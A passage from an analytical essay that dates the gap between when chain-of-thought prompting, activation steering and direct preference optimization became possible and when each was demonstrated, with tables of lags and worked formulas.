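| GPT-3 without a waiting list | November 2021 | 2 months |

The longest lag is 28 times the shortest. Chain-of-thought prompting combines written working with few-shot prompting, and the two dates in 2017 come before few-shot prompting existed, so neither is the earliest-possible date. OpenAI put example translations in GPT-2's prompt in February 2019, so the earliest-possible date is about then, which makes the lag 35 months.

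In 2017, people could use step-by-step solutions only by training a model on thousands of them. Wei and colleagues point out that such large collections are expensive to make. Few-shot prompting reduced the number of solutions needed to eight.

Researchers had published on arithmetic word problems since at least 2014, so the problem had been framed before GSM8K appeared. They could also have seen the technique work without GSM8K. Wei and colleagues also tested it on MAWPS, a collection from 2016. On its multi-step problems, the 175-billion-weight model's score rose from 33.8% to 91.7%, a bigger gain than on GSM8K. On the one-step problems, its score fell slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%. A researcher who tested only easy problems would have seen no reason to continue, but harder ones had been available for years.

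The end of the waiting list is a poor start date for a different reason. All nine authors worked at Google and had access to LaMDA, which the company had announced in May 2021, eight months before their paper, so they could try the idea without OpenAI's permission. Outsiders on the waiting list had to wait until November 2021. The two months between then and the paper are a fair measure of how long the technique had been open to everyone, but a poor measure of how long it had been open to the people who found it.

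### Players found it in 2020

Some outsiders had not been waiting either. AI Dungeon was a text adventure game in which a language model wrote the story as the player typed. In July 2020 its makers began offering paying players a version that ran on GPT-3, which players could also use to ask the model questions unrelated to the game. That month, a reader's email in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020) pointed to players who were using it to hold such conversations. By August, access cost $10 a month after a free week, according to a commenter in the MetaFilter thread *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020).

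Branwen credits the discovery of step-by-step prompting to these players and to early users of OpenAI's own service, and dates it to July 2020. GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems, but users found that it could solve some of them if they wrote a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the steps. Branwen's guide to the model, *GPT 3*, describes a maths problem that GPT-3 did not solve in one step but did solve in a dialogue with Holo, an anime character.

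In a forum post called *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, one player tried this to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, with mixed results. In one session the model removed the first number from the list, and in another it added that number to a running total. It correctly added 9, 3, 4 and 5 to get 21, though the player had to discard two responses that were not answers. In other attempts it gave 5 as the sum of 0 and 4, and 1,241 as the sum of 115 and 23.

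The player admitted to almost giving up several times. Commenters who tried to reproduce the result struggled, and one warned that the most impressive transcripts would tend to be those where the human had quietly done much of the work. That criticism is fair here, because the player divided the problem into steps and carried the total from one session to the other.

These posts were public and written, so they can count as a first demonstration, though a weak one, because nobody had measured how often the method failed or systematically compared it with asking for the answer directly. If the posts count, the discovery date moves to July 2020 and the lag from the GPT-3 paper shrinks from 20 months to 2. The lags from GSM8K and the end of the waiting list become −15 and −16 months, so neither was necessary for the discovery.

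Another candidate is the scratchpad paper by Maxwell Nye and colleagues, which appeared at the very end of November 2021. They had models predict the result of a computer program by first writing out what each line did, and also tried long addition. Most of this work resembles the older approach of training a model on worked steps, but according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they also used few-shot prompts. Ending the count at this paper shortens every lag in the table by two months, which makes the lag from the end of the waiting list less than two weeks.

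Branwen says that several groups independently rediscovered the technique after the players did, which suggests that it was not very hard to find for people who had spent time with the model. Most academic researchers did not have access to the model. In June 2021 Branwen was still advising readers either to wait for access to OpenAI's service or to use a much smaller free model, because the version in AI Dungeon had become so poor. Much of the delay between the players' discovery and the papers may therefore have come from restricted access and from academics not reading gaming forums.

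There was probably some neglect too, because a simpler version came later. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough to make a model write out its reasoning, without any examples. Researchers demonstrated this in May 2022, four months after the version that needed eight worked solutions.

### What counts as a suitable model

The results for small models are why the count starts in 2020 instead of 2017 or 2019. Someone who tried chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, would probably have got worse answers and given up. But the size at which the technique starts to work is uncertain.

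Wei and colleagues wrote that chain-of-thought prompting helps only in models with around 100 billion weights, and Branwen puts the threshold above 80 billion. Both figures are too high, since the table shows that PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion. The same model improved from about 7% to 85% at joining the last letters of two names. PaLM also gained far more on GSM8K at 62 billion weights than LaMDA did at 137 billion, so the number of weights is only a rough guide to whether a model is suitable.

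Lowering the threshold to 62 billion weights does not change the start date, because GPT-3 had 175 billion and the largest comparable model before it, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion. Any threshold between those two sizes gives the same date, May 2020.

The lag would begin earlier, and last 27 months instead of 20, if the technique worked on a model such as T5, which Google released in October 2019 with 11 billion weights. The smallest version of PaLM, with 8 billion weights, did slightly worse on GSM8K with the technique, but its accuracy at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible rose from 55.1% to 75.2%. An earlier date is therefore conceivable, at least for some tasks, though results from a small 2022 model may not hold for one from 2019.

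The date could also be later. The GPT-3 that scored 46.9% was text-davinci-002, which Wei and colleagues presumed to be one of OpenAI's later InstructGPT models, with extra training in following instructions, rather than the model of May 2020. The evidence that the 2020 model could benefit comes mainly from the enthusiasts' transcripts, and many of those came from AI Dungeon, which ran an altered version. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used the game to collect questions that GPT-3 got wrong, but when Douglas Summers-Stay put the same questions to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly. Running the eight worked examples on the original model would give better evidence, if someone still has its weights.

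A later finding makes it harder to say what counts as a failure. Language models usually produce text by greedy decoding, picking the most likely next piece every time. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) found that when a model followed less likely alternatives instead, some of them led it to write out its reasoning without being asked. The model tended to be more confident in the answers it reached this way, and Wang and Zhou used that confidence to pick out the better answers. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) reports that the method raised the GSM8K score of PaLM-2 Large, a 2023 Google model, from 34.8% to 63.2%.

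This result shows that a model can have an ability that does not appear in its usual answers. An older model that seemed unable to reason in steps may therefore have been able to, so suitable models may have existed before 2020. This does not yet justify changing the date, because PaLM-2 is three years newer than GPT-3. Choosing among alternative continuations is also a different technique from adding worked examples to a prompt, so if it worked on T5, only the decoding method would have an earlier start date.

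The earliest-enabled date should rest on what is known now about the models people had then, because whether a technique would have worked on them does not depend on whether anyone expected it to. If someone shows that eight worked examples improve T5's answers, then the technique was available in October 2019, even though nobody knew it. But the test has to use the technique in the form people first discovered. A model that responds only to a prompt refined over years of later research was not suitable for someone working in 2019.

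Whether researchers neglected the method depends partly on what they knew at the time. In 2019 they had seen few signs that a language model could do arithmetic, so it would have been reasonable not to try the method on T5, even if it would have worked. By August 2020, forum posts described the method, which gave researchers working on mathematical reasoning a reason to try it, and anyone could do so for $10. The case for neglect is therefore strongest for the 17 months from then to January 2022.

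## Activation steering: a method first shown on an old model

Activation steering has a firmer start date than chain-of-thought prompting, whose date depends partly on guesses about how older models would have responded to it. The researchers who introduced activation steering in May 2023 demonstrated it on GPT-2 XL, whose weights had been public since November 2019.

Steering changes a model's output without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. It changes the activations, the numbers a model calculates between its input and its prediction. Activations depend on the text, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one use to the next. Leong listed the technique among simple advances in alignment, and it uses only subtraction, multiplication and addition.

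### Love minus hate

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. Between layers, it represents each piece of text as a list of 1,600 numbers, and each layer adds its results to that list. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues changed these lists partway through the calculation.

They started with two short prompts that differ in the quality they wanted to control, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each prompt, recorded the activations going into one chosen layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. The result is called a steering vector. When the model then processed a user's prompt, they multiplied the steering vector by a chosen strength, added it to the activations at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual:

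h′ = h + c(h<sub>+</sub> − h<sub>−</sub>)

Here h stands for the activations for the user's prompt, h<sub>+</sub> and h<sub>−</sub> for those of the two contrasting prompts, and c for the strength. If one of the 1,600 numbers is 3 for "Love" and 1 for "Hate", the difference is 2, and a strength of 5 adds 10 to the corresponding number in h.

The subtraction is meant to remove what the activations for "Love" and "Hate" have in common, such as reflecting that each prompt is a single English word at the start of a text. The team got poor results from adding "Love" alone. However, a reader found little difference between the two versions in a blind comparison, so the second prompt may not always be necessary.

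In the team's best-known example, the prompt was "I hate you because". GPT-2 XL continued it with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". When the team added the love-minus-hate vector before layer 6 at a strength of 5, the model instead continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team picked this example from 30 attempts, partly to avoid swearing, and picked most of its other examples from three attempts each.

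The systematic tests are better evidence. One vector was meant to make the model talk about weddings. At the best layer, over 90% of the steered outputs contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. The team also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Steering reduced perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about the wedding industry and left it almost unchanged on sentences about shipping. Adding the word "weddings" before each sentence reduced it by 11% on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the shipping ones. So steering did not have the same effect as adding a word to the prompt, and it disturbed unrelated text less.

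The team also added a vector of random numbers, scaled to the same size as a steering vector. The output hardly changed, which suggests that the steering vector's effect came from its direction and not just its size.

### Ten years, forty-two months or three

Changing a meaning by adding and subtracting lists of numbers was an old idea by 2023. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that it worked on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

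Starting in 2015, researchers did the same with image generators. To make a "smile vector", they averaged the internal codes of many smiling faces and subtracted the average for faces that were not smiling. Adding this vector to the code for another face made that face smile. In one collection of photographs, the women smiled more often than the men, so the vector also made faces look less masculine until the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women in the two groups. Contrasting prompts can have the same problem if they differ in more than the intended quality.

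| Starting event | Date | Lag to May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on word vectors | 2013 | About 10 years |
| Smile vectors and similar edits in image generators | 2015–2016 | About 7 years |
| OpenAI releases the smallest GPT-2 | February 2019 | 51 months |
| OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 | November 2019 | 42 months |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness | September 2021 | 20 months |
| Meta releases LLaMA to researchers | February 2023 | 3 months |

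The ten-year lag starts before anyone had a language model of the right kind. Word vectors represent words one at a time, and the transformer did not exist until 2017. The image work is closer to activation steering because it changed what a network generated, but nobody could infer from it that a language model would still produce sensible text if someone altered its calculations halfway through.

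Turner's team showed that steering works on GPT-2 XL, a much less capable model than LLaMA. If the team had used only new models, the three-month lag would have been easy to defend, because people could have argued that steering needs a model with richer representations of concepts such as love than GPT-2 has. The team also used the technique in its original form, as a fair test on an old model requires.

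The experiment shows that the lag had begun by November 2019, but it may have begun even earlier. OpenAI had trained the full GPT-2 by February 2019 but released it in stages because of concerns about misuse. The smallest version, with roughly a twelfth as many weights, came out that month. Turner's team published a demonstration for this version alongside the one for GPT-2 XL, and a reader used it to build a vector that switched the output to something resembling French. The French was terrible, but the small model also wrote terrible French without steering. If this counts as working, the lag is 51 months.

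Larger models were not always easier to steer. The team reported that results on Vicuna, a 13-billion-weight model from 2023, were about as good as those on GPT-2 XL or slightly better, but that GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, was harder to work with.

An experiment in 2023 could still have depended on something people lacked in 2019. One candidate is the description of a transformer as a running list that each layer reads and adds to, which researchers set out clearly in December 2021. This description makes the method easier to think of, and counting from that date gives a lag of 17 months. But the transformer had worked this way since 2017, and other researchers were already changing GPT-2's activations in 2019, so the description was probably helpful but not necessary.

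### Why the weights had to be public

GPT-3 was far more capable than GPT-2 and had existed since May 2020, but outsiders could not have used it for steering. Steering requires reading the activations at a layer, changing them and continuing the calculation from there. OpenAI's service took in text and returned text, without giving users access to the activations. Paid access was therefore enough for chain-of-thought prompting but not for steering.

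The end of OpenAI's waiting list in November 2021 is therefore irrelevant to steering. People inside OpenAI could have steered GPT-3 from the day the company finished training it. Outsiders needed a model with public weights, and the strongest of those was usually well behind the strongest model in existence. Anyone giving an enabled date for steering has to specify both the model and who had access to its internals.

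GPT-2 XL also required little computing power. It ran on a single graphics chip, and the team provided a notebook that could be run from a web browser on a rented chip. Making a steering vector takes one run of the model for each contrasting prompt, and the team found each of its vectors in only a few minutes. By 2020, thousands of students and researchers could have afforded the experiment.

### A problem framed before the model, or after it

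TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. It let researchers measure and compare truthfulness, so September 2021 is a reasonable framing date for a method that makes models more truthful. But Turner's team was steering topic and sentiment in May 2023, and researchers had been trying to control the sentiment of generated text since at least 2018. Measured from 2018, the lag is about five years. The latest of the three start dates is still November 2019, because the problem was older than the model.

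TruthfulQA is a better fit for a similar method published a month later. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to factual correctness, and moved the activations that way while the model answered. They needed questions with answers marked true or false. For each attention head, a part of a layer that carries information between words, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether an answer was true. They then steered only the heads where true and false answers differed most.

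According to Turner and colleagues, this method shifts the activations at every position in the text instead of only some, and it needs dozens of examples, while their own method, activation addition, needs as few as two prompts.

Li and colleagues experimented on LLaMA and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other researchers made from it in March 2023. The lag to June 2023 is 21 months if it starts with TruthfulQA and 4 months if it starts with LLaMA. The right start date depends on whether older public models would have been good enough. A model can only be steered towards a fact that it has learned, so success at steering GPT-2 towards weddings does not show that the method would have made it more truthful. GPT-J came out in June 2021, before TruthfulQA, and its weights are public, so anyone can still test the method on it. If the method makes GPT-J noticeably more truthful, the lag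 is 21 months.

### People who nearly found it

In December 2019, a month after GPT-2's full release, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues published the Plug and Play Language Model, a method for steering GPT-2 through its activations. They used a separate classifier to score the text for a quality such as positive sentiment. At each step, they calculated how to adjust the activations to raise that score, then let the model continue. With this method, GPT-2 could continue a sentence about a dead dog in a cheerful tone.

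In May 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues came closer. They added a random vector to the activations of the smallest GPT-2, then adjusted the vector repeatedly until the model produced a sentence they had chosen. This worked almost every time. They also changed the sentiment of sentences by adding and subtracting the vectors they had found. But each vector required its own round of optimisation, the same kind of repeated adjustment that developers use to train a model. Turner's team got the vector by subtraction, without optimisation.

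Whether these earlier papers shorten the lag depends on how broadly the technique is defined:

| Definition of the technique | First demonstration | Lag from November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering text by changing a model's activations | December 2019 | 1 month |
| Steering text by adding a fixed vector to the activations | May 2022 | 30 months |
| Doing so with a vector calculated by subtraction alone | May 2023 | 42 months |

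One researcher who commented on the 2023 post argued for something like the broadest definition. He saw all of these methods, including the ones for images, as variations on one idea, and pointed out that taking a simple average is roughly the same as one step of optimisation. On this view, the field found steering promptly and spent the next three years refining it.

That is reasonable as a history of the idea, but the three methods differ a lot in practice. The first requires a classifier and extra computation for every word, and the second requires a new round of optimisation for every vector. With subtraction, the user can think of a pair of prompts and see the result within minutes. This simplicity makes the lag look like neglect, so the lag should end in May 2023, when somebody demonstrated subtraction.

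The earlier papers still bear on whether the method was neglected, because they show that capable people were working on the problem. These researchers succeeded with more complicated methods, so they had less reason to look for a simpler one. Their work therefore doesn't provide the failed attempts that patent lawyers prefer as evidence of difficulty. Optimisation was also the natural choice for people trained in machine learning, because it keeps adjusting a vector until it works, whereas subtraction works only if the model already represents love and hate in a convenient way.

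Few people seem to have expected activation steering to work. Most computer programs crash or produce nonsense if someone adds numbers to their memory halfway through a calculation, and Turner's team wrote that they were surprised the method worked. They had reason to try it because a similar method had worked earlier in 2023 on a small network that guided a mouse through a maze. When they subtracted a "cheese vector", the mouse ignored the cheese. ReLU similarly reached machine learning through a student who had worked in another field.

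### How easily a first attempt could have failed

Someone who tried subtraction in 2020 might have chosen the wrong prompts and given up. The team's vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case, with a space in front, had little effect. One wedding vector destroyed the model's grammar at a strength of 100, while the model still wrote readable text with the anger vector at 2,000. Some vectors worked best in early layers and others in later layers.

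The team also spent about an hour trying to make GPT-2 XL write in French and failed. A reader then succeeded with what he called an even dumber approach. He took three sentences from Wikipedia, made versions that began in English and ended in French, and added up the differences between these and the English originals to get a vector. When the team tried his vector on GPT-2 XL, the output switched to French, though it wasn't very coherent. The team replied that there were many more such vectors to be found.

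These failures could explain why someone who tried for an afternoon missed the method, but they don't explain a 42-month delay very well. If one pair of prompts in five worked, a researcher who tested ten pairs would have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>), and the tests would take perhaps a day. In the search for sex in bacteria, by contrast, each new strain took months to prepare.

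Another likely explanation is that something made the discovery more probable in 2023. Turner and colleagues describe the truthfulness work as independent of theirs, yet the two papers appeared only a month apart that year. If two groups had each been equally likely to publish in any of the 43 months from November 2019 to June 2023, the chance of their publishing within a month of each other would have been about 5% (1 − (42/43)<sup>2</sup>).

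Li and colleagues mention one possible cause, a series of recent papers that had found meaningful directions in the activations of language models. One from December 2022 had used such a direction to separate true statements from false ones. More people were also studying how language models work internally by then. Both changes would make the lag shorter in researcher-years than in calendar years. But none of those people needed a better model than GPT-2 to see the first results, so the growth in interest explains the delay but doesn't show that an earlier discovery was impossible.

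### How much the delay cost

A delay of 42 months matters less if the technique is weak, and the results outside the wedding tests are mixed. A later revision of the paper by Turner and colleagues includes tests on newer models. They had each model continue 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke offensive text and used an automatic scorer to rate the results. Lower figures are better in both columns:

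| Model and method | Toxicity | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta, 2022), no steering | 0.134 | 8.9 |
| OPT, prompted to be less toxic | 0.200 | 54.3 |
| OPT, steered | 0.112 | 13.8 |
| LLaMA-3 (Meta, 2024), no steering | 0.114 | 6.3 |
| LLaMA-3, steered | 0.108 | 6.7 |

Steering reduced toxicity by 16% on OPT but by only 5% on LLaMA-3, and it made OPT's writing somewhat worse. In a separate test with a steering strength of 2, steering made outputs 5 to 20 percentage points more likely to be about the chosen topic, except when the topic was art.

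Later researchers made the method more reliable by using more examples. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the differences in activations over many pairs of positive and negative examples of a behaviour, such as factual and made-up answers. They then added the average at every position after the user's prompt. The two examples in a pair also differ in accidental ways. If these accidental differences are independent from pair to pair, averaging over n pairs shrinks them by a factor of √n, so 100 pairs would reduce them to a tenth.

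Even so, steering has not replaced simpler methods. In 2025 a large comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models found that prompting controlled the output best, followed by fine-tuning, and that both did better than any method that works on activations.

The delay may have mattered more than this suggests, because current models are a poor guide to how useful steering would have been in 2020. Developers have since trained their models to follow instructions, and GPT-2 had no such training. OPT also lacked it, and the prompt made OPT's output more toxic and much less fluent, while steering made it less toxic. So steering may have been most useful in the years before anyone had demonstrated it.

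The delay may also have slowed research into how language models work. A classifier can show that information about love is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering provides evidence that the model does use it, because changing the activations changes the output. Researchers could have gotten this evidence from GPT-2 in 2019, three years before many of them began looking for such directions in the activations of larger models.

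## Direct preference optimization: a derivation from known formulas

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a way to fine-tune a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. It appeared in May 2023, the same month as activation steering. Its inventors found it by rearranging published formulas, the oldest from 1952. The derivation doesn't require a language model, so the case for a very early start date looks stronger than it did for steering or chain-of-thought prompting.

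### The older method

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also found that people struggled to give texts consistent numerical scores, so the team trained GPT-2 on people's choices instead.

The language model wrote four continuations of a passage, and a worker picked the best. A second network, called a reward model, learned to give higher scores to the texts people chose. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores.

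A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people have judged, so a language model that drifts too far from its starting point can earn high scores with nonsense. Ziegler's team therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's probabilities moved away from the original's. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, even if the scores were perfect, the best strategy without a penalty would be to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. After training on 5,000 choices, Ziegler's model wrote vivid descriptions that people preferred to the original's 86% of the time.

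PPO runs four models at once: the one in training, a copy of the original, the reward model, and a critic that estimates the expected score. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement "computationally brittle". The results also depend on settings that researchers must tune.

### The derivation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the older method's goal but found a simpler way to reach it. For a given prompt, let q(y) be the original model's probability of writing answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The goal is to choose p to maximise the average, over answers drawn from p, of

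r(y) − β log(p(y)/q(y))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The averaged logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

This problem has an exact solution:

p\*(y) = q(y) e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

The best model multiplies each answer's original probability, q(y), by e<sup>r(y)/β</sup>, which grows with the reward. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over every possible answer, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

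To check the solution, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this expression for r(y) into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p\*. The first term does not depend on p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* maximizes the objective.

Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 pieces of text at each step, so there are about 10<sup>113</sup> possible continuations of 24 pieces.

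DPO avoids this with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y<sub>1</sub> to answer y<sub>2</sub>:

e<sup>r(y<sub>1</sub>)</sup> / (e<sup>r(y<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + e<sup>r(y<sub>2</sub>)</sup>) = σ(r(y<sub>1</sub>) − r(y<sub>2</sub>))

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both, and it cancels when the rearranged formula replaces each reward:

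σ(β log(p\*(y<sub>1</sub>)/q(y<sub>1</sub>)) − β log(p\*(y<sub>2</sub>)/q(y<sub>2</sub>)))

The last step is to replace p\* with p, the model in training, and adjust p's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. The calculation needs only the probabilities that two models give to two answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

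### One comparison with numbers

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers and that β is 1:

| Answer | Original probability q | Reward r | q × e<sup>r</sup> | Best probability p\* | log(p\*/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.386 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.916 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.470 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.470 |

Z is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6, and its logarithm is 0.470. The last column is therefore 0.470 below the reward in every row, but A and B still differ by 1.386, just as their rewards do. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer A to B with probability σ(1.386), or 80%.

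Training starts with p equal to q, so both logarithms are 0 and the formula gives a 50% chance that a person picks A. If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Training then makes A more likely and B less likely. When p reaches p\*, the predicted chance is 80% and the loss for that comparison has fallen to 0.223.

Training stops there because DPO weights each comparison by how wrong the prediction was. Out of ten people, eight pick A, and each of their choices pushes A up with a weight of 0.2. The other two pick B, and each of their choices pushes A down with a weight of 0.8. Both sides total 1.6, so they balance.

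A simpler guess, such as raising the chosen answer and lowering the rejected one by equal amounts, would have given eight pushes against two, and the model would have kept moving. Rafailov and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on summaries, and the model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. So the derivation helped people find a rule they could not easily have found by trial and error.

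### Dating the steps

The exact solution reached machine learning partly from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) considered a controller that receives a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for changing what a system would do by itself. It showed that a formula then gives the best controls if the value of each future state is known. Miroslav Kárný had proposed a related approach in 1996. The earliest source that Rafailov and colleagues cite for the solution is Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper on training robots, *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*.

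In November 2016, *Sequence Tutor*, by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, applied the same kind of penalty to programs that generate sequences, to keep their behaviour close to that of an already trained model.

For language models, Rafailov and colleagues cite *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, which Tomasz Korbak and three co-authors published in June 2022. Korbak, Perez and Buckley had stated the solution a month earlier. It had already appeared in the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, in a passage about a test with an artificial reward. Ziegler and colleagues wrote the exponent as βr instead of r/β, either by mistake or because they used β differently.

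Rewriting the reward in terms of the model also has a close precedent. *IQ-Learn* (2021) dealt with imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's behaviour. Some earlier methods proposed a reward, ran reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour under it, and then revised the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that IQ-Learn instead learns a single function that determines both the reward and the behaviour. Stefano Ermon co-wrote both *IQ-Learn* and the DPO paper, although the DPO paper does not cite *IQ-Learn*.

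| Starting event | Date | Lag to May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley and Terry publish their formula | 1952 | 71 years |
| Todorov solves control problems with a KL penalty | 2006 | About 17 years |
| *Sequence Tutor* applies the penalty to a trained model | November 2016 | 78 months |
| Ziegler and colleagues train GPT-2 on human choices | September 2019 | 44 months |
| *IQ-Learn* makes a similar substitution | June 2021 | 23 months |
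| Anthropic publishes a large collection of human choices | April 2022 | 13 months |

### Whether the count can start in 1952

The earliest-possible date for DPO depends on its newest component, so it can't be taken from the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the oldest. If the exact solution counts as a component, the lag cannot start before its publication and shrinks from 71 years to about 17, or 27 if Kárný's version is close enough.

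The objection to this is that a competent person can often derive a missing formula, unlike a missing vacuum tube. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published their divergence in 1951, and the proof above uses little beyond that divergence, logarithms and averages. Physicists had used a formula of the same form since the nineteenth century to describe how energy is distributed among molecules. A mathematician in 1952 with a reason to want the solution could probably have worked it out in an afternoon. 1952 is therefore a defensible start under Potter's rule, under which a missing part doesn't count if the team could have made it.

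By the same argument, many mathematical techniques would have very long lags. Each formula follows from earlier ones, so the earliest possible date can keep moving back towards the axioms. Mathematicians also leave little evidence of how hard a technique was to find. A laboratory that fails for five years may leave notebooks and grant reports, but someone who rearranges an equation and sees nothing useful leaves no record that a historian could count as a failed attempt.

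A mathematician in 1952 did not have the question DPO answers, which is how to change a model to suit people's choices while keeping it close to what it was. No theorem leads to that goal. Researchers chose it because they had language models that wrote well and didn't want to spoil them. Ziegler's team combined the three elements of the question in September 2019, using human comparisons, a penalty for drifting from the original model, and a pretrained language model. The 44 months between that work and DPO are therefore a much better measure of how long DPO had been available to find than the 71 years since 1952.

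### What the derivation left to test

A proof is enough to establish a theorem, but a training method also has to work on a computer with limited data. The derivation shows that DPO and the older method have the same best solution if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, there are enough comparisons, and the model is flexible enough to represent the answer. It does not show that training will get close to that solution. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that there is still no theoretical guarantee on how much a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward.

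The algebra alone would not have set a discovery date, but the derivation and the tests came out in the same paper, so only the start of the lag is in dispute. It depends on what the tests required:

| Test | Model | Model available | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing film reviews positively | GPT-2 Large, 774 million weights | August 2019 | A sentiment classifier, which ranked 150,000 pairs |
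| Summarising Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | June 2021 | Human choices that OpenAI published in 2020 |
| Answering questions in dialogue | Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 2023 | Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 dialogues |

The film-review test used a model of the same size as the one Ziegler's team had fine-tuned in 2019. A classifier, rather than people, chose the more positive of two continuations, and Ziegler's team had built a classifier for the same purpose. On this test DPO earned more reward than PPO for any given amount of drift from the original model, even when PPO could use the classifier's own scores. So DPO passes the older-model test, as activation steering did, and someone could have shown in 2019 that it worked.

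The other two tests are stronger evidence that DPO works in practice. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Neither GPT-J nor GPT-4 existed in 2019, but GPT-2 XL did, and Ziegler's team had paid people to judge summaries. With Anthropic's data, outsiders could run a realistic dialogue test. Counting from April 2022 therefore measures how long outsiders had good chatbot data, not how long anyone could have known that the method worked.

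### Two groups that had the formula

Ziegler's team had written down almost everything the derivation needs. They fitted their reward model with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to four options, and Z cancels from that version as well. They also used the exact solution, but only to check PPO. They drew many texts from the original model and reweighted them by the formula to estimate the highest reward that any model could earn. PPO fell well short of this after two million texts, though longer training closed most of the gap. This check required them to derive the best model from a known reward, and gave them no reason to derive the reward from the best model.

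They may also have had a reason to pass over a method like DPO. They got the summaries people liked best by collecting new human choices throughout training, as the model changed, even though this made the software so complicated that a bug in one part broke the whole process. A method that learned from a fixed collection of choices would have looked like a step backwards, at least for summaries.

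Korbak and colleagues came close by a different approach in May 2022. They argued that reinforcement learning was a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, and treated the exact solution as the real target. They discussed ways to approximate it, but said they took the reward model as given. That assumption ruled out the shortcut, because Z cancels only when someone combines fitting the reward with training the language model. They also wrote that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood", which suggests that few people using the older method had thought much about its mathematics.

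These near misses are fairly good evidence that the step was harder to see than it looks now. Korbak and colleagues knew the formula and wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning, but did not find DPO. However, they were only three people writing a short paper, and DPO appeared just a year later.

The team that found DPO began by looking for an alternative to PPO. According to the note on contributions in their paper, Archit Sharma started a discussion of using weighted regression instead, the kind of method Peters and Schaal had used. Rafael Rafailov derived the formula, and Eric Mitchell ran the first experiments. The team also tried a public dialogue model that someone else had trained with PPO, and could not find a prompt or setting at which it did better than a plain Pythia model.

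OpenAI had specialists who could make PPO work, so it had less to gain from a replacement. Far more outsiders probably wanted one after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback. The lag from that release to DPO is six months. That short lag helps to explain why DPO appeared when it did, but if we started counting there, we would excuse everyone who used PPO before 2022 and never looked for a simpler method.

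### How DPO compares with PPO now

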